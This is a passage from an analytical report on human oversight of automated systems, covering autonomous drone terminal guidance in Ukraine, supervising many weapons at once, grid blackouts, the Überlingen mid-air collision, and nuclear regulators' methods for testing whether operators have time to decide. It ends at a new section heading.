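Both sides in the war in Ukraine have built drones that can complete an attack without a pilot's control. *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (Hunder, 2025) describes drones that lock on to the image of a target and keep flying towards it after the pilot loses contact. A pilot with the call sign Mex said he could not have hit what appeared to be a Russian tank 20 kilometres away without such guidance. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* reports that Russia's Tyuvik drone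 works similarly, with its developers saying it strikes by itself after an operator has determined the target. According to Trench Art, AI guidance spread widely on Ukraine's short-range drones in 2025 and reached its medium-range strike drones in 2026.

In the basic version, the last human decision comes at lock-on. The Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine* explains that the pilot selects an object on the screen while the video link still works, and simple machine vision then guides the drone to it. If the link fails, the drone makes its final approach without human control, like a homing missile. One manufacturer says its version raised a brigade's hit rate from 20% to 80%. Even if that preliminary figure is right, it doesn't measure how well pilots chose their targets.

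It is less clear what the operator has decided when the software has some latitude. Hunder also quotes Mex as saying that he can mark a point two or three kilometres from a car and the drone will adjust to the car, because its developers trained it on vehicles. Mex has then chosen a place and a kind of object, and the software selects the particular object. If there are two cars on the road, he may not have decided which of them to attack. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) quotes a UN expert group's wording of September 2026, which covers weapons that can identify, select and engage a target "without intervention by a human being operating the system". Locking on to one visible tank seems to fall outside that wording, but it is harder to say whether Mex's example does.

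Distance also matters, because a target can change while the weapon is in flight. At 120 kilometres an hour, a drone takes one minute to fly two kilometres and 50 minutes to fly a hundred. A soldier can surrender within a minute, and in 50 minutes a vehicle can change hands or fill with civilians. The Kyiv Independent describes a test in which a reconnaissance drone photographed a car and sent the images to a cheap attack drone, which then went to find it. Rain blurred the attack drone's camera and sent it off course for about 20 minutes before it corrected itself. The developers hope to extend this kind of guidance to a hundred kilometres or more, which would leave much more time between the human decision and the impact.

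Ukraine's long-range drones switch from manual guidance to autonomous control for the final approach, according to the defence ministry, as reported in Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long-range drone strike system* (2026). Their software also recognises military equipment in live video. Ukraine maintains that a human must make every decision to strike.

Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) relays a claim that around mid-2024, near Chasiv Yar, ten Ukrainian drones cut their own communications link, searched for targets and killed Russian soldiers without a human taking part in the final decision. The claim comes from one drone developer, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, and Kyiv has not confirmed it. It will be hard to check, because a drone without a link may leave no operator log or video. In Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t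 exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, a programmer in Ukraine's National Guard says that existing systems have only "task-level autonomy", such as tracking and terminal guidance.

### One supervisor and many weapons

Ukraine has fewer soldiers than Russia, and its developers hope software will free pilots from steering each drone. One pilot could then supervise several drones, but would have less attention for each.

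Suppose a supervisor needs 15 seconds to check a target, and the weapon fires after a minute unless the supervisor vetoes the shot. With four targets at once, the supervisor has just enough time to check them all. With twelve, eight attacks go ahead unchecked, although a human is still formally on the loop. If each shot needed approval, the weapon would not fire at those eight targets within the minute. That is safer for bystanders, but may be fatal for a ship facing twelve missiles. For this reason, Hawley accepts a high level of automation against saturation attacks, and warns that operators who supervise too closely could be overwhelmed.

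The supervisor also comes to rely on summaries. On the Vincennes, Rogers practised "command by negation", in which subordinates act unless the commander objects. While he directed a gun battle and dealt with a jammed gun, his own display stayed on the boats. He could have vetoed the attack on the airliner at any time before he ordered it, but he knew about the aircraft only from what others told him.

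*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) concludes that control in the sense of close supervision does not suit forces with many robots per person and unreliable communications. It proposes borrowing from mission command, in which a commander states the purpose and the constraints and leaves subordinates to work out the rest. This describes well how one person could direct twenty drones, but mission command depends on subordinates who understand the purpose and notice when an order no longer serves it. The paper gives a mixed answer on whether machines can meet several of mission command's principles. Until they can do so reliably, commanders will have to rely mainly on the constraints they set.

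### Limits set in advance

Limits on area, duration and target type can partly replace live supervision, because they keep the weapon within circumstances that a person could check beforehand. A smaller area contains fewer people and objects that the weapon could hit by mistake, and an empty stretch of sea is easier to check than a town. A shorter run leaves less time for the situation to change. Capping the number of shots limits how many times the weapon can repeat an error.

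Limits on target type only work if the sensors can tell the types apart. Kate Bondar of CSIS told the Kyiv Independent that the software on Ukrainian drones could distinguish a tank from a human but not a soldier from a civilian. A commander could therefore restrict such a drone to tanks but could not reliably restrict it to enemy soldiers. The criteria must also fit the place where the weapon is used. The British inquiry into the loss of the Tornado concluded that they should be much tighter, based on the missiles Iraq was known to have.

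Safe return corridors limit the area in which a weapon may fire. They would have protected the Tornado even with a failed transponder, provided that its crew stayed inside them and the battery knew the corridors' locations. They would have given the F/A-18 less protection, because the system was engaging a false track that met its criteria for a ballistic missile.

A drone also needs an accurate position to stay within a boundary. Jamming often degrades satellite navigation along with the control link, and an enemy can feed a drone false positions. Ukraine's long-range drones instead compare the ground below with stored satellite images, but a drone that has lost its position may cross a boundary without detecting it. A timer that disarms the warhead is a useful backstop because it needs neither a link nor a position. The time limit still has to be short enough that what the person checked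 at launch is likely to be true when the weapon strikes.

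## Operators and automation in power grids, nuclear plants and other infrastructure

Operators of power grids and other infrastructure divide work between people and machines largely by speed. Protective devices act in fractions of a second, automatic controllers in seconds, and people in minutes to hours. A short circuit leaves nobody time to react, so power engineers set limits in advance. People control the fastest devices only through these settings, so a bad one can do its damage before anyone in the control room notices.

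### The layers of a power grid

When a tree touches a high-voltage line, protective relays and circuit breakers usually disconnect the line within about a tenth of a second. The breakers often reclose automatically in case the fault has cleared. If it has not, they open again and stay open.

Automatic controllers keep a power grid's supply and demand in balance. When a large power station fails, the grid's frequency falls, and governors at other stations raise their output within seconds. Automatic generation control makes up the remaining shortfall over the following minutes. If the frequency falls too far, relays disconnect blocks of customers to save the rest of the grid, a step called load shedding.

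Voltage needs separate control because it differs from place to place. It depends largely on reactive power, which flows back and forth between equipment and the grid without doing useful work. Generators can automatically supply reactive power to raise the voltage or absorb it to lower the voltage. Gouverneur's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal* lists other measures as manual, including switching lines and connecting shunt reactors, which are large coils that absorb reactive power.

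Grid operators monitor the network on a computer system that collects measurements and raises an alarm when one crosses a limit. According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004), a program called a state estimator fits these measurements to a model of the network, and a second program, contingency analysis, uses the result to simulate the loss of another line or plant. The grid should be able to survive any single loss, and if it no longer can, operators have to change something before the next failure.

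| Layer | Typical time | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Relays and circuit breakers | About a tenth of a second | Choose the settings beforehand |
| Automatic load shedding | Under a second once the frequency crosses a threshold | Choose the thresholds and the order of disconnection |
| Governors and voltage regulators | Seconds | Set targets and limits |
| Automatic generation control | A signal every few seconds, with effects over minutes | Watch, and suspend it if necessary |
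| Measurements and alarms | New data every 2 to 4 seconds | Notice and interpret changes |
| State estimator and contingency analysis | Every 5 minutes or so, or on demand | Check the results and plan a response |
| Operator action | Minutes to half an hour | Switch equipment, call power stations, disconnect customers |
| Operational planning | Hours to a day ahead | Schedule generation and maintenance |

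Other infrastructure has similar layers of automatic and human control. A nuclear reactor's protection system inserts the control rods within seconds when a measurement crosses a limit, and the operators then manage the cooling for hours or days. Water operators often have longer to think because tanks hold a reserve. Air traffic controllers normally act minutes ahead to keep aircraft apart, and an onboard system warns the pilots if that fails.

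### The North American blackout of 2003

On 14 August 2003 a blackout hit parts of eight US states and Ontario, an area with about 50 million people. It began in the territory of FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility. By then both FirstEnergy and MISO, which oversaw the reliability of FirstEnergy's grid, had spent much of the afternoon without tools they relied on.

MISO's early-warning tools failed first, at about 12:15, when its state estimator produced a result with too large an error because the model did not show that a line was out of service. An analyst corrected the model but forgot to switch the program's automatic five-minute cycle back on, and went to lunch. His colleagues noticed at about 14:40, but by then another line was also out and missing from the model, and the program could not reach a solution. An operator mistakenly told the engineer working on the problem that this line was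 in service. The tools were not fully working again until 16:04, two minutes before the cascade began.

At 13:31, a 597-megawatt unit at FirstEnergy's Eastlake power station shut down. FirstEnergy did not check whether its grid could survive another loss.

The last valid alarm reached FirstEnergy's control room at 14:14. The alarm program had stalled while processing one event, and new data piled up behind it. FirstEnergy had no separate alarm to report that the program had failed. The rest of the system kept collecting accurate measurements, so the operators could have checked their lines by working through many separate screens. They had no apparent reason to do so, because the alarm screen would also have been quiet if nothing was wrong.

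At 14:41 the server that hosted the alarm program failed. A backup took over its software, including the stalled program, and failed 13 minutes later. Screens that normally refreshed every one to three seconds then took up to 59 seconds. Charts in the control room drew flat lines because their pens kept repeating the last valid measurement, and the investigators found no sign that anyone noticed. The computers automatically paged the IT staff, who restarted the main server by 15:08 and believed they had solved the problem. The IT staff had not told the operators about the problem and did not ask them whether the alarms were working.

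People outside FirstEnergy's control room could see that something was wrong. At 14:32 the neighbouring utility AEP called about a shared line that had tripped and reclosed, but FirstEnergy's operator had no alarm for it and dismissed the report. Staff at the Perry nuclear plant called about what looked like line failures nearby, and MISO called about a possible overload. The operators discounted these calls because they were relying on outdated information about the grid, even though the calls were the best evidence that it was outdated.

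Between 15:05 and 15:41 three major lines touched overgrown trees and failed. They were carrying 44%, 88% and 93% of their emergency ratings, so none was overloaded, but each loss pushed more power onto the lines that remained. At 15:42 an operator finally told the IT staff that the alarms were not working. Only a complete restart would have fixed them, but the staff decided against it because the grid was already precarious and the operators would have had even less information during the restart.

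Another major line tripped at 16:05:57, an hour after the first of the three tree contacts, and started the cascade. By 16:12 parts of the north-eastern grid had split into separate electrical islands. Nobody could have managed the last stage by hand, since lines between Michigan and Ohio were disconnecting within seconds of each other. But the Los Angeles Times' *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout* reports that investigators concluded FirstEnergy could have prevented the blackout by disconnecting part of its system around Cleveland. The operators had time to do this before the cascade began, but did not know it was necessary.

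The North American Electric Reliability Council's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) blames the decisions of people and organisations and refuses to count "the alarm processor failed" as a cause. That is fair to the extent that FirstEnergy's alarm software had failed before and the company had no monitor on it. Blaming the operators for not looking harder would be less fair, because research on vigilance shows that people are poor at watching for rare events. A simple program that warned them when the alarm software stopped responding would have helped more than a reminder to stay alert.

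### The Iberian blackout of 2025

Continental Spain and Portugal lost power at 12:33 on 28 April 2025. Investigators appointed by ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission grid operators, found that excessive voltage had caused the collapse, the first of its kind in Europe. Their *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) describes a slow build-up followed by an extremely fast collapse.

The voltage in Spain varied significantly from 10:30. Later the grid also started to oscillate, and the Spanish and French operators took measures they had agreed for such cases. These damped the oscillations but raised the voltage, which stayed within the permitted range. Operators had also disconnected some shunt reactors while the voltage was low. At 12:32 only about 58% of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was connected.

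At 12:32:57 the grid lost 355 megawatts of generation in Granada. Another 727 megawatts disconnected in Badajoz 19 seconds later, and 928 megawatts across several provinces one second after that. Generators disconnect at high voltage to prevent damage, but these generators had been holding the voltage down by absorbing reactive power, so each loss raised it for the others. By 12:33:21 the alternating-current lines to France and Morocco had also disconnected.

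That was 24 seconds after the first loss. An operator might have read an alarm in that time, but connecting another reactor meant choosing one, checking the effect and switching it by hand, which Power Magazine notes operators did not have time to do. Automatic load shedding did act, but engineers had designed it for a shortage of power. Disconnecting customers also reduces the load on the lines, which tends to raise their voltage, so load shedding could not stop this kind of cascade.

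The operators had two hours to act before 12:32:57, but according to pv magazine, they had no real-time view of the gap between the reactive power the system needed and what generators were supplying. Some conventional generators did not follow their voltage-control requirements, and many renewable plants were on settings that did not respond to voltage.

Other important decisions had been made well before that day. Spain allowed its 400-kilovolt grid to run at up to 435 kilovolts, compared with 420 in Portugal. Meyer-Tien points out in *Entsoe presents final report for Iberia power outage* that generators could switch off at 435 or 440 kilovolts, which left almost no margin. Regulators and plant owners had set these limits, and the control room could not change them in half a minute.

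UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) quotes the panel's finding that Spain and Portugal would have lost synchronism with the rest of Europe "even with significantly higher inertia values". Inertia is the tendency of heavy spinning generators to resist changes in frequency, and some commentators blamed the blackout on a lack of it. The panel instead called for better voltage control, including equipment that responds dynamically, and for emergency plans that can cope with fast changes in voltage.

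The two blackouts therefore need different remedies. FirstEnergy needed to tell its operators that they had lost their alarms. In Spain, better information would have helped during the morning, but only automatic equipment with suitable settings could have acted once the generators began to disconnect.

### Conflicting orders over Überlingen

Automatic equipment can also give the right instruction and still fail if a person gives the opposite order. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were approaching each other at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. Both carried TCAS, a system that detects nearby aircraft through their transponders. At that height, it warns pilots of traffic about 48 seconds before the closest approach and issues an instruction to climb or descend at about 35 seconds. The two aircraft's computers coordinate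 so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend.

The controller responsible for both aircraft, at the Swiss air traffic control centre in Zurich, was working alone at two workstations while a colleague rested, a practice his managers had tolerated for years. He was busy guiding a late arrival on another screen and radio frequency. Maintenance had put the radar into a fallback mode, which removed the visual warning of conflicts between aircraft. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from the German air accident investigation bureau (BFU), found that he did not know the warning was missing and that the system did not show this. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the conflict two minutes before the collision and tried to phone him eleven times, but could not get through.

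The controller noticed the danger late and told the Tupolev's crew to descend 43 seconds before the collision. Seven seconds later, TCAS instructed the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. A copilot on the Tupolev pointed out the "climb" instruction, but the commander replied that the controller was "guiding us down". The controller, who received no automatic notice of TCAS instructions, repeated his order to descend. The Boeing's crew obeyed TCAS, so both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board.

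According to the US Federal Aviation Administration's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, the Russian airline taught its pilots to put the controller first, while the Boeing's operator taught its pilots to follow TCAS, so neither crew was simply ignoring its training. The manufacturer's guide called TCAS a "backup" to air traffic control in one place but told pilots to follow it against a controller's orders in another. International rules were also incomplete and partly contradictory.

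The collision would probably not have happened if both crews had followed TCAS or both had followed the controller. Switzerland said in a statement that BFU published with its report that the first TCAS instructions would have kept the aircraft safely apart. If both crews had followed only the controller, the Boeing would have stayed at 36,000 feet, about 1,100 feet above the point where the Tupolev hit it.

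A similar conflict had nearly caused a collision in January 2001, when a Japanese controller confused two flight numbers and told a climbing Boeing 747 to descend. Its crew obeyed him instead of TCAS, while the other aircraft descended on TCAS instructions. The two aircraft missed each other after a violent manoeuvre that seriously injured nine people. Japan's recommendations did not reach ICAO, the UN's civil aviation agency, until a few weeks after the Überlingen collision.

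In November 2003, ICAO changed its procedures to stress that pilots should follow TCAS and never manoeuvre against it. Giving priority to the machine makes sense because it communicates with both aircraft, recalculates every second and intervenes only when ordinary separation has failed. The BFU's recommended wording still lets pilots refuse an instruction that would endanger the aircraft. An override that a person could use for any reason would bring back the conflict, because the other crew could not know about it.

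### AI in control rooms

Most of the AI being tested or used in control rooms in 2025 and 2026 gives forecasts or advice. Grid operators use machine learning to predict demand and the output of wind and solar farms. Nobody approves each forecast separately, and an error can carry through into the generation schedule even though the forecasting system takes no action itself.

The grid tools described earlier, such as GridOptions, also recommend actions, but operators still decide whether to carry them out. In July 2025, California's grid operator, CAISO, announced a trial of generative AI to analyse reports of equipment outages, a task that otherwise involves a lot of reading for engineers. At Diablo Canyon, California's last nuclear plant, staff use a generative AI tool to search technical documents, but the tool does not operate the reactor.

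AI for fault detection compares readings from equipment such as transformers and pumps with normal patterns, and engineers decide whether to inspect or shut down a machine. Some local power networks automatically isolate a damaged section and reroute supply around it. These networks generally use fixed rules that engineers can test in advance, so they are more like protective relays than learning systems.

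The line between advice and control is least settled in cyber defence. Software can monitor operational technology (the computers and controllers that run a physical process) and alert staff to unusual traffic. Some products can also block connections automatically. That may stop an intruder before a person could respond, but a false alarm could cut the operators off from their own equipment. An operator who allows automatic blocking therefore needs to decide beforehand which connections the software may never cut, and ensure that control room staff learn of every block at once.

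### Manual fallback

When automation fails, people have to do its work with less information than usual. After losing its alarms, FirstEnergy could have phoned neighbouring utilities to compare readings and assigned someone to check its displays continuously. Both methods are slow, and neither could help until staff realised they needed it. A fallback plan therefore has to specify both how operators will find out that a tool has failed and what they should do next.

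The Zurich control centre's written rules allowed one controller to be left in charge only if the radar and communications systems were working properly and the visual conflict warning was operational. Maintenance that night meant these conditions were no longer met, but nobody called the second controller back. Management had issued directives about the work, but they did not explain its effect on the equipment, and the controllers had not read them.

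The centre's controllers also had little chance to practise working in the radar's fallback mode. They had two refresher days a year and an annual untimed, open-book multiple-choice test, but no practical test. Bahrain, where the Boeing's operator was based, argued that simulated work in fallback mode should have been an essential part of their training. The BFU recommended regular simulator exercises in emergency procedures.

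Operators need to practise manual work because they lose the skills for it when a machine usually does the job. A drill can also expose practical faults, such as a backup phone line that does not work, before an emergency does. Johnson (2004), in *Review of the BFU Überlingen Accident Report*, puts more weight on preparing for the maintenance itself, and finds that the Swiss organisations had missed chances to learn from two earlier near misses. Preparation and practice complement each other, since a good risk assessment might have kept both controllers at work, and practice would have helped them once the equipment was off.

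Restoring a grid after a blackout requires staff to fall back on a large manual operation. They have to start some power stations without outside electricity, then reconnect lines and customers in small steps so that supply and demand stay balanced. Restoration took about 12 hours in Portugal and almost 16 in Spain. ENTSO-E's panel recommended improving restart capability, testing and communications.

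### How infrastructure differs from weapons

Engineers understand the physics of a power grid well enough to reconstruct an accident in simulation. Investigators of the 2003 blackout reran their simulation with the Eastlake unit in service and found that the first tree contact would then not have threatened overloads above emergency limits. No comparable calculation can establish whether a man near a military vehicle is a fighter. But engineers who know the physics may still not have considered every combination of events. The Iberian cascade was new to Europe even though each part of it was familiar.

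Infrastructure often has a safe state. A relay can disconnect a line and a protection system can shut down a reactor, usually with acceptable consequences if the alarm was false. Safe states have limits, since a reactor still needs cooling after it shuts down, a blackout endangers hospital patients and an aircraft cannot stop in mid-air. For a weapon, the comparable option is holding fire, but that may be the most dangerous choice for a ship under missile attack.

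Outside investigation is routine in critical infrastructure. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* explains that European rules required an expert panel after an incident of that size, and that specialists from two unaffected grid operators led it. The panel published the facts within about five months and its conclusions within eleven. Nine months after the strike on the school in Minab, the Pentagon had published neither facts nor conclusions. Armed forces also investigate accidents, as the Patriot and Vincennes inquiries show, but they often control both the evidence and its release.

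Infrastructure operators usually have no opponent trying to deceive their sensors or exploit their rules. ENTSO-E's board chair, Damian Cortinas, said the investigation into the Iberian blackout had found no sign of a cyberattack, according to The Sun's *Iberian blackout first known caused by excessive voltage, report says*. But in December 2015 hackers broke into three Ukrainian electricity companies, opened circuit breakers remotely and cut off about 225,000 customers. The companies restored power within hours by sending crews to the substations to close the breakers by hand.

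## Whether a person has time to decide

Control room operators in Spain had 24 seconds to act once generators began to disconnect in April 2025. FirstEnergy's operators in Ohio had about an hour after a power line first touched a tree in 2003, but they spent more than half of it unaware that their alarms had failed.

A person's time budget runs from the first usable warning to the last moment at which an action still changes the outcome. That moment comes before the harm itself, because an action needs time to take effect: a valve has to close, or an interceptor has to reach its target. If the time available runs from the warning to the harm, a person can control the outcome only when

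time to notice + understand + decide + act + take effect + margin < time available

The steps mostly follow one another, so a delay in noticing leaves less time to decide. The margin is there for mistakes and surprises.

### How nuclear regulators test operators' time

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) applies this inequality when deciding whether a nuclear plant can rely on a person for a safety task. Its *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions* (2007), or NUREG-1852, covers tasks done in response to fires. In 1975 a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama damaged the cables of safety systems meant to back each other up. The NRC then required barriers or distance between such systems. Some plant owners planned instead to send staff to work valves and switches by hand, so the NRC needed a way to judge whether the staff could do it in time.

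NUREG-1852 defines the available time as the time between the cue for an action and the harm that follows if nobody acts. It divides the operators' work into diagnosis, which ends with the decision to act, and implementation, which includes fetching tools, walking to the equipment, operating it and checking that it worked. An action is feasible if a crew can complete it in the available time, and reliable only if different crews can do so repeatedly and under varying conditions. One success in three attempts shows only that the action is feasible.

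Engineers first calculate the time available, allowing for both fast and slow fires. They then estimate how long diagnosis and implementation take, and check the estimate in a timed demonstration. They compare the two times, then allow for whatever the demonstration left out, such as smoke, a locked door, a stiff handwheel or a colleague who works slowly in breathing apparatus. The plant should pick the crew at random and leave the tools in their usual places, because a crew that had just rehearsed with everything to hand would be faster than one in a real fire.

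In 2004 an expert panel suggested that allowing twice the demonstrated time would reasonably cover these uncertainties, so a task that took 15 minutes in the demonstration would need 30 minutes available. The NRC published the panel's reasoning as an example but did not make doubling a rule.

The NRC's *Guidance for Evaluating Credited Manual Operator Actions* (2016) extends the approach beyond fires. The margin can be the longest time a crew would need to recover from any single credible error. The NRC reviews margins under 30 minutes more closely. Crews then perform the task on a simulator of the plant, and each crew's time plus the margin, not just the average, must fit within the time available. If no manual strategy works, the plant should consider automation.

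The industry standard ANSI/ANS-58.8 began with a simpler method. The American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Design Criteria for Safety-Related Operator Actions* (1994) set minimum times that a design had to allow before engineers could count on an operator to act. If the design allowed less time, the action had to be automated. Engineers can apply such a rule before they have a control room to test, but they have to trust its numbers. In 1995 the NRC's advisory committee opposed using the standard to settle a long-running question about operator actions because its technical basis was not available for review. The NRC's 2016 guidance adds that the standard's times come from tests on analogue controls and may be wrong for newer ones. The current edition, the American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2024), covers methods for calculating,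 validating and tracking the times.

An emergency procedure can set a precise time limit without adequate evidence that operators can meet it. The NRC's *Information Notice No. 97-78* (1997) describes a change to emergency procedures at Salem Unit 2 in New Jersey. After a small leak of reactor coolant, operators would have 11.3 minutes to switch the emergency cooling to another source of water, starting when an alarm signaled that its supply tank was running low. The company lacked adequate evidence that they could do this in the worst case, in which a valve failed to close automatically. Its simulator could not reproduce that failure, and its analysis had ignored possible operator errors.

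### A missile approaching a ship

The same arithmetic applies to air defence. Suppose a hypothetical missile flies at 300 metres per second and a ship's radar detects it 25 kilometres away, roughly where a missile skimming the waves would come over the horizon. It would hit the ship in about 83 seconds.

If an interceptor has to hit the missile at least 4 kilometres from the ship, 70 seconds remain before the missile is too close. The interceptor takes about 5 seconds to fly that far, so the crew must launch it within 65 seconds. If the radar and computer take 10 seconds to establish a track and raise the alarm, the crew has 55 seconds to notice the alarm, understand it, decide and fire.

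| | 300 m/s, detected at 25 km | 900 m/s, detected at 25 km | 300 m/s, detected at 100 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight time to the ship | 83 s | 28 s | 333 s |
| Time until the missile is 4 km away | 70 s | 23 s | 320 s |
| Time left for people | 55 s | 8 s | 305 s |

Tripling the missile's speed cuts the crew's time to decide to about a seventh of what it was, because the machines still take 15 seconds. Detecting the slower missile at 100 kilometres, for instance with an aircraft's radar, would give the crew about five minutes.

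The calculation assumes that the object is a missile. The Patriot crew that fired at the British Tornado believed they had about a minute to decide, but there was no deadline because the aircraft was returning to land. A crew that doubts the identification should also doubt the deadline based on it.

### A thousand targets in a day

Staff reviewing a list of proposed targets may have enough time for any one of them but not for all of them. Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets in 24 hours and a proper review of each takes 20 minutes. These numbers are also illustrative. The thousand is close to the reported number of first-day strikes on Iran, but no public figures show how long the reviews took.

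Completing 1,000 reviews a day at 20 minutes each takes 20,000 minutes of work. A post staffed around the clock provides 1,440 minutes a day, so 14 posts are needed. With three eight-hour shifts, that means 42 people, before allowing for breaks. Ten posts could either keep to 20 minutes per review and leave 280 reviews for the next day, or cut each review to 14.4 minutes. At the 20 seconds per target that a source described for Lavender in Gaza, one person could approve all 1,000 in under six hours.

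Even 14 posts are too few in practice, because targets arrive unevenly and some reviews take longer than others. Reviewers who have nothing to do at four o'clock cannot save those minutes for a rush at five. For a single reviewer with random arrivals and variable review times, a standard formula from queueing theory gives the average wait as

review time × ρ / (1 − ρ)

where ρ is the load, the share of time the reviewer is busy. At 50% load, a target waits 20 minutes on average. At 80% it waits 80 minutes, at 90% three hours, and at 95% more than six hours. The term 1 − ρ is the reviewer's spare capacity, which is all there is to clear a backlog, and the wait grows sharply as it approaches zero.

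Several posts that share one queue cope better, but they have the same problem near full load. Under the same assumptions, the long-run averages for 1,000 targets a day are:

| Posts | Load | Average wait before a review starts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 139% | Grows without limit |
| 14 | 99% | About 3 hours |
| 15 | 93% | About 12 minutes |
| 16 | 87% | About 5 minutes |
| 17 | 82% | About 2 minutes |

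With 14 posts, the queue would take weeks to reach its average, so the wait on the first day would be shorter than average. But the first extra post makes by far the biggest difference, and a staff planned to match the average workload exactly does not include that post.

Waiting also makes the evidence older. A vehicle that was alone when the software flagged it may have a family next to it three hours later. Commanders who see the queue grow may tell reviewers to hurry, which clears the queue but makes the checks worse. The NRC's 2016 guidance calls performance under high workload "fragile", even when operators are still accurate and on time, because they have little or no capacity to handle a further complication.

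### How quickly people take back control

Researchers have measured the return from automation to manual control most thoroughly in cars. In the automated driving they study, the driver can watch a video but has to take over when the car signals. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles on these handovers. It measures takeover time from the car's signal to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking.

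Across 520 cases in earlier research, average takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds. Four vehicle manufacturers reported 1,143 takeovers, and each company's average was between 0.83 and 3.10 seconds. Takeover time depends a good deal on conditions. In one experiment, young drivers with no other task took 2.58 seconds in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in heavy traffic.

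Some drivers take much longer than average. A car that allowed only the average time would give many drivers too little, and the NRC looks at each crew separately for the same reason.

*Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) notes that takeover time alone does not show whether a takeover was safe, because safety also depends on the driver's mental load and understanding of the situation. Liang and colleagues report that drivers with little time take over quickly but badly, and tend to overreact. With more time, they respond more slowly but drive better. Extra time eventually stops helping, and drivers may mistake a very early request for a false alarm and ignore it.

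These figures are probably optimistic for weapons operators. A driver can see the road and has practised braking for years, while an air-defence operator has to work out from symbols and numbers what an object is. In the example of the fast missile, an operator who needed three seconds to re-engage would have five left to decide whether to fire.

There is less direct evidence on how time pressure affects professional operators. In 1982, the NRC's *Item B-17* assumed that trained operators fail about 1 time in 100 in the highly stressed first phase of an emergency and 1 time in 1,000 later, and that automatic controls fail 1 time in 10,000. These figures were inputs to a cost-benefit calculation, not measurements, and the NRC acknowledged very large uncertainties in the result.

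The NRC closed the issue in 2000 without requiring more automation, although the assumptions seem to favour it. It cited other improvements since 1978, including better training, plant-specific simulators and emergency procedures based on symptoms. These procedures let operators respond to a symptom, such as a falling water level, before they know which accident caused it. This shortens the most uncertain part of the time budget without replacing the operator.

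### Whether a faster enemy forces people out

Supporters of autonomous weapons often argue that a side that waits for a person to decide will lose to a side whose machines decide in seconds. They conclude that both sides have to remove the person from the decision.

The case for automatic firing is convincing for defence against fast missiles. A crew with eight seconds cannot properly approve each shot, and a ship might sink if its crew had to. Even then, people can set limits beforehand and shut the system down after a mistake. Mistakes also do military harm, since the response to Patriot's friendly-fire shootings in 2003 effectively took the system out of the fight.

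For planned attacks, the argument is much weaker, because approval is often not the slowest step. Suppose an aircraft needs two hours to reach a target and the review takes 20 minutes. Dropping the review saves 20 minutes out of 140 if it would have come before the flight, and no time if staff would have done it during the flight.

It also matters whether physics or people set the deadline. No commander or grid operator can lengthen the flight of a missile or the 24 seconds of the Spanish cascade. Buildings do not move, however, so no physical limit required US forces to hit more than 1,000 targets in Iran in a day, or the US Army to aim for a thousand targeting decisions an hour. There can be good military reasons for choosing such a pace, such as surprise, but commanders should weigh them against the errors that the resulting shortage of time will cause.

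In many cases, the time available depends partly on the target and partly on the commander's choices. A mobile missile launcher may drive away in ten minutes, but the commander still decides how many launchers to pursue at once and how many people check them. In Iran, staff reportedly checked mobile launchers first, which made sense, but the fixed site in Minab was the kind of target that could have waited.

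Long before AI, armed forces dealt with fast opponents partly by letting people closer to the action decide. Hepworth and colleagues, who want to move the human role from control to command, describe mission command as a way of delegating time-sensitive decisions to leaders at every level. A lieutenant who doesn't have to ask headquarters saves time, and a person still makes the decision.

The argument for automating to gain speed is harder to answer when two sides are racing to automate. If both do, neither gains an advantage in speed, and both have less time to correct a mistake. But a country that holds back alone may still be worse off, so restraint in the fastest kinds of combat probably depends on both sides holding back.

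### Ways to gain time

People can make part of the decision in advance. NUREG-1852 distinguishes reactive actions, which operators take after diagnosing a fault, from preventive ones. In a preventive action, operators follow a procedure to protect certain equipment as soon as they know where the fire is, without further diagnosis. Safe corridors for returning aircraft are a similar advance decision in air defence. But planners have to foresee the circumstances. A fire may damage the equipment before anyone reaches it, and the crew then has to find and correct the fault.

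Earlier warning can also give a person more time to decide. *Assessment of Timing Parameters Used in Risk Assessments* (Lawrence and Kadambi, 2022) describes time as one of the most uncertain inputs in reactor safety analysis and says that most assumptions about it are deliberately pessimistic. For example, analysts assume that a large coolant pipe breaks in half instantly, with core damage minutes later if nothing intervenes. Lawrence and Kadambi object that a pipe would normally crack and leak first, and that monitors would detect the leak. If so, operators have much longer to act than the analysis suggests. Lawrence and Kadambi want to cut the cost of regulation, and their argument depends on the monitors working, but it is worth checking whether a deadline is real before removing a person because of it.

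An organization can slow the tempo where it chose that tempo. Nuclear plants can install fire barriers rated for one or three hours, which delay the damage or make the manual action unnecessary. A targeting staff with ten posts could limit itself to releasing the 720 targets a day that it can review in full, though some targets would escape and the campaign might take longer. A ship under attack cannot slow the tempo, because the enemy sets it.

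More staff can shorten a queue but do little to help with a single decision that has to be made in 55 seconds. Staff also have to be free to do the work. Under the NRC's fire guidance, a plant cannot count someone on fire-brigade duty as the person who will operate a valve during the same fire. By the same logic, an analyst who spends half the shift preparing new target files should count as only half a reviewer. In the example of 1,000 targets, filling 17 posts over three shifts would take 51 people. That is more than twice the size of the US Army's 20-person Maven cell but far fewer people than worked in the cell's Iraq war predecessor.

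## What the person knows when deciding

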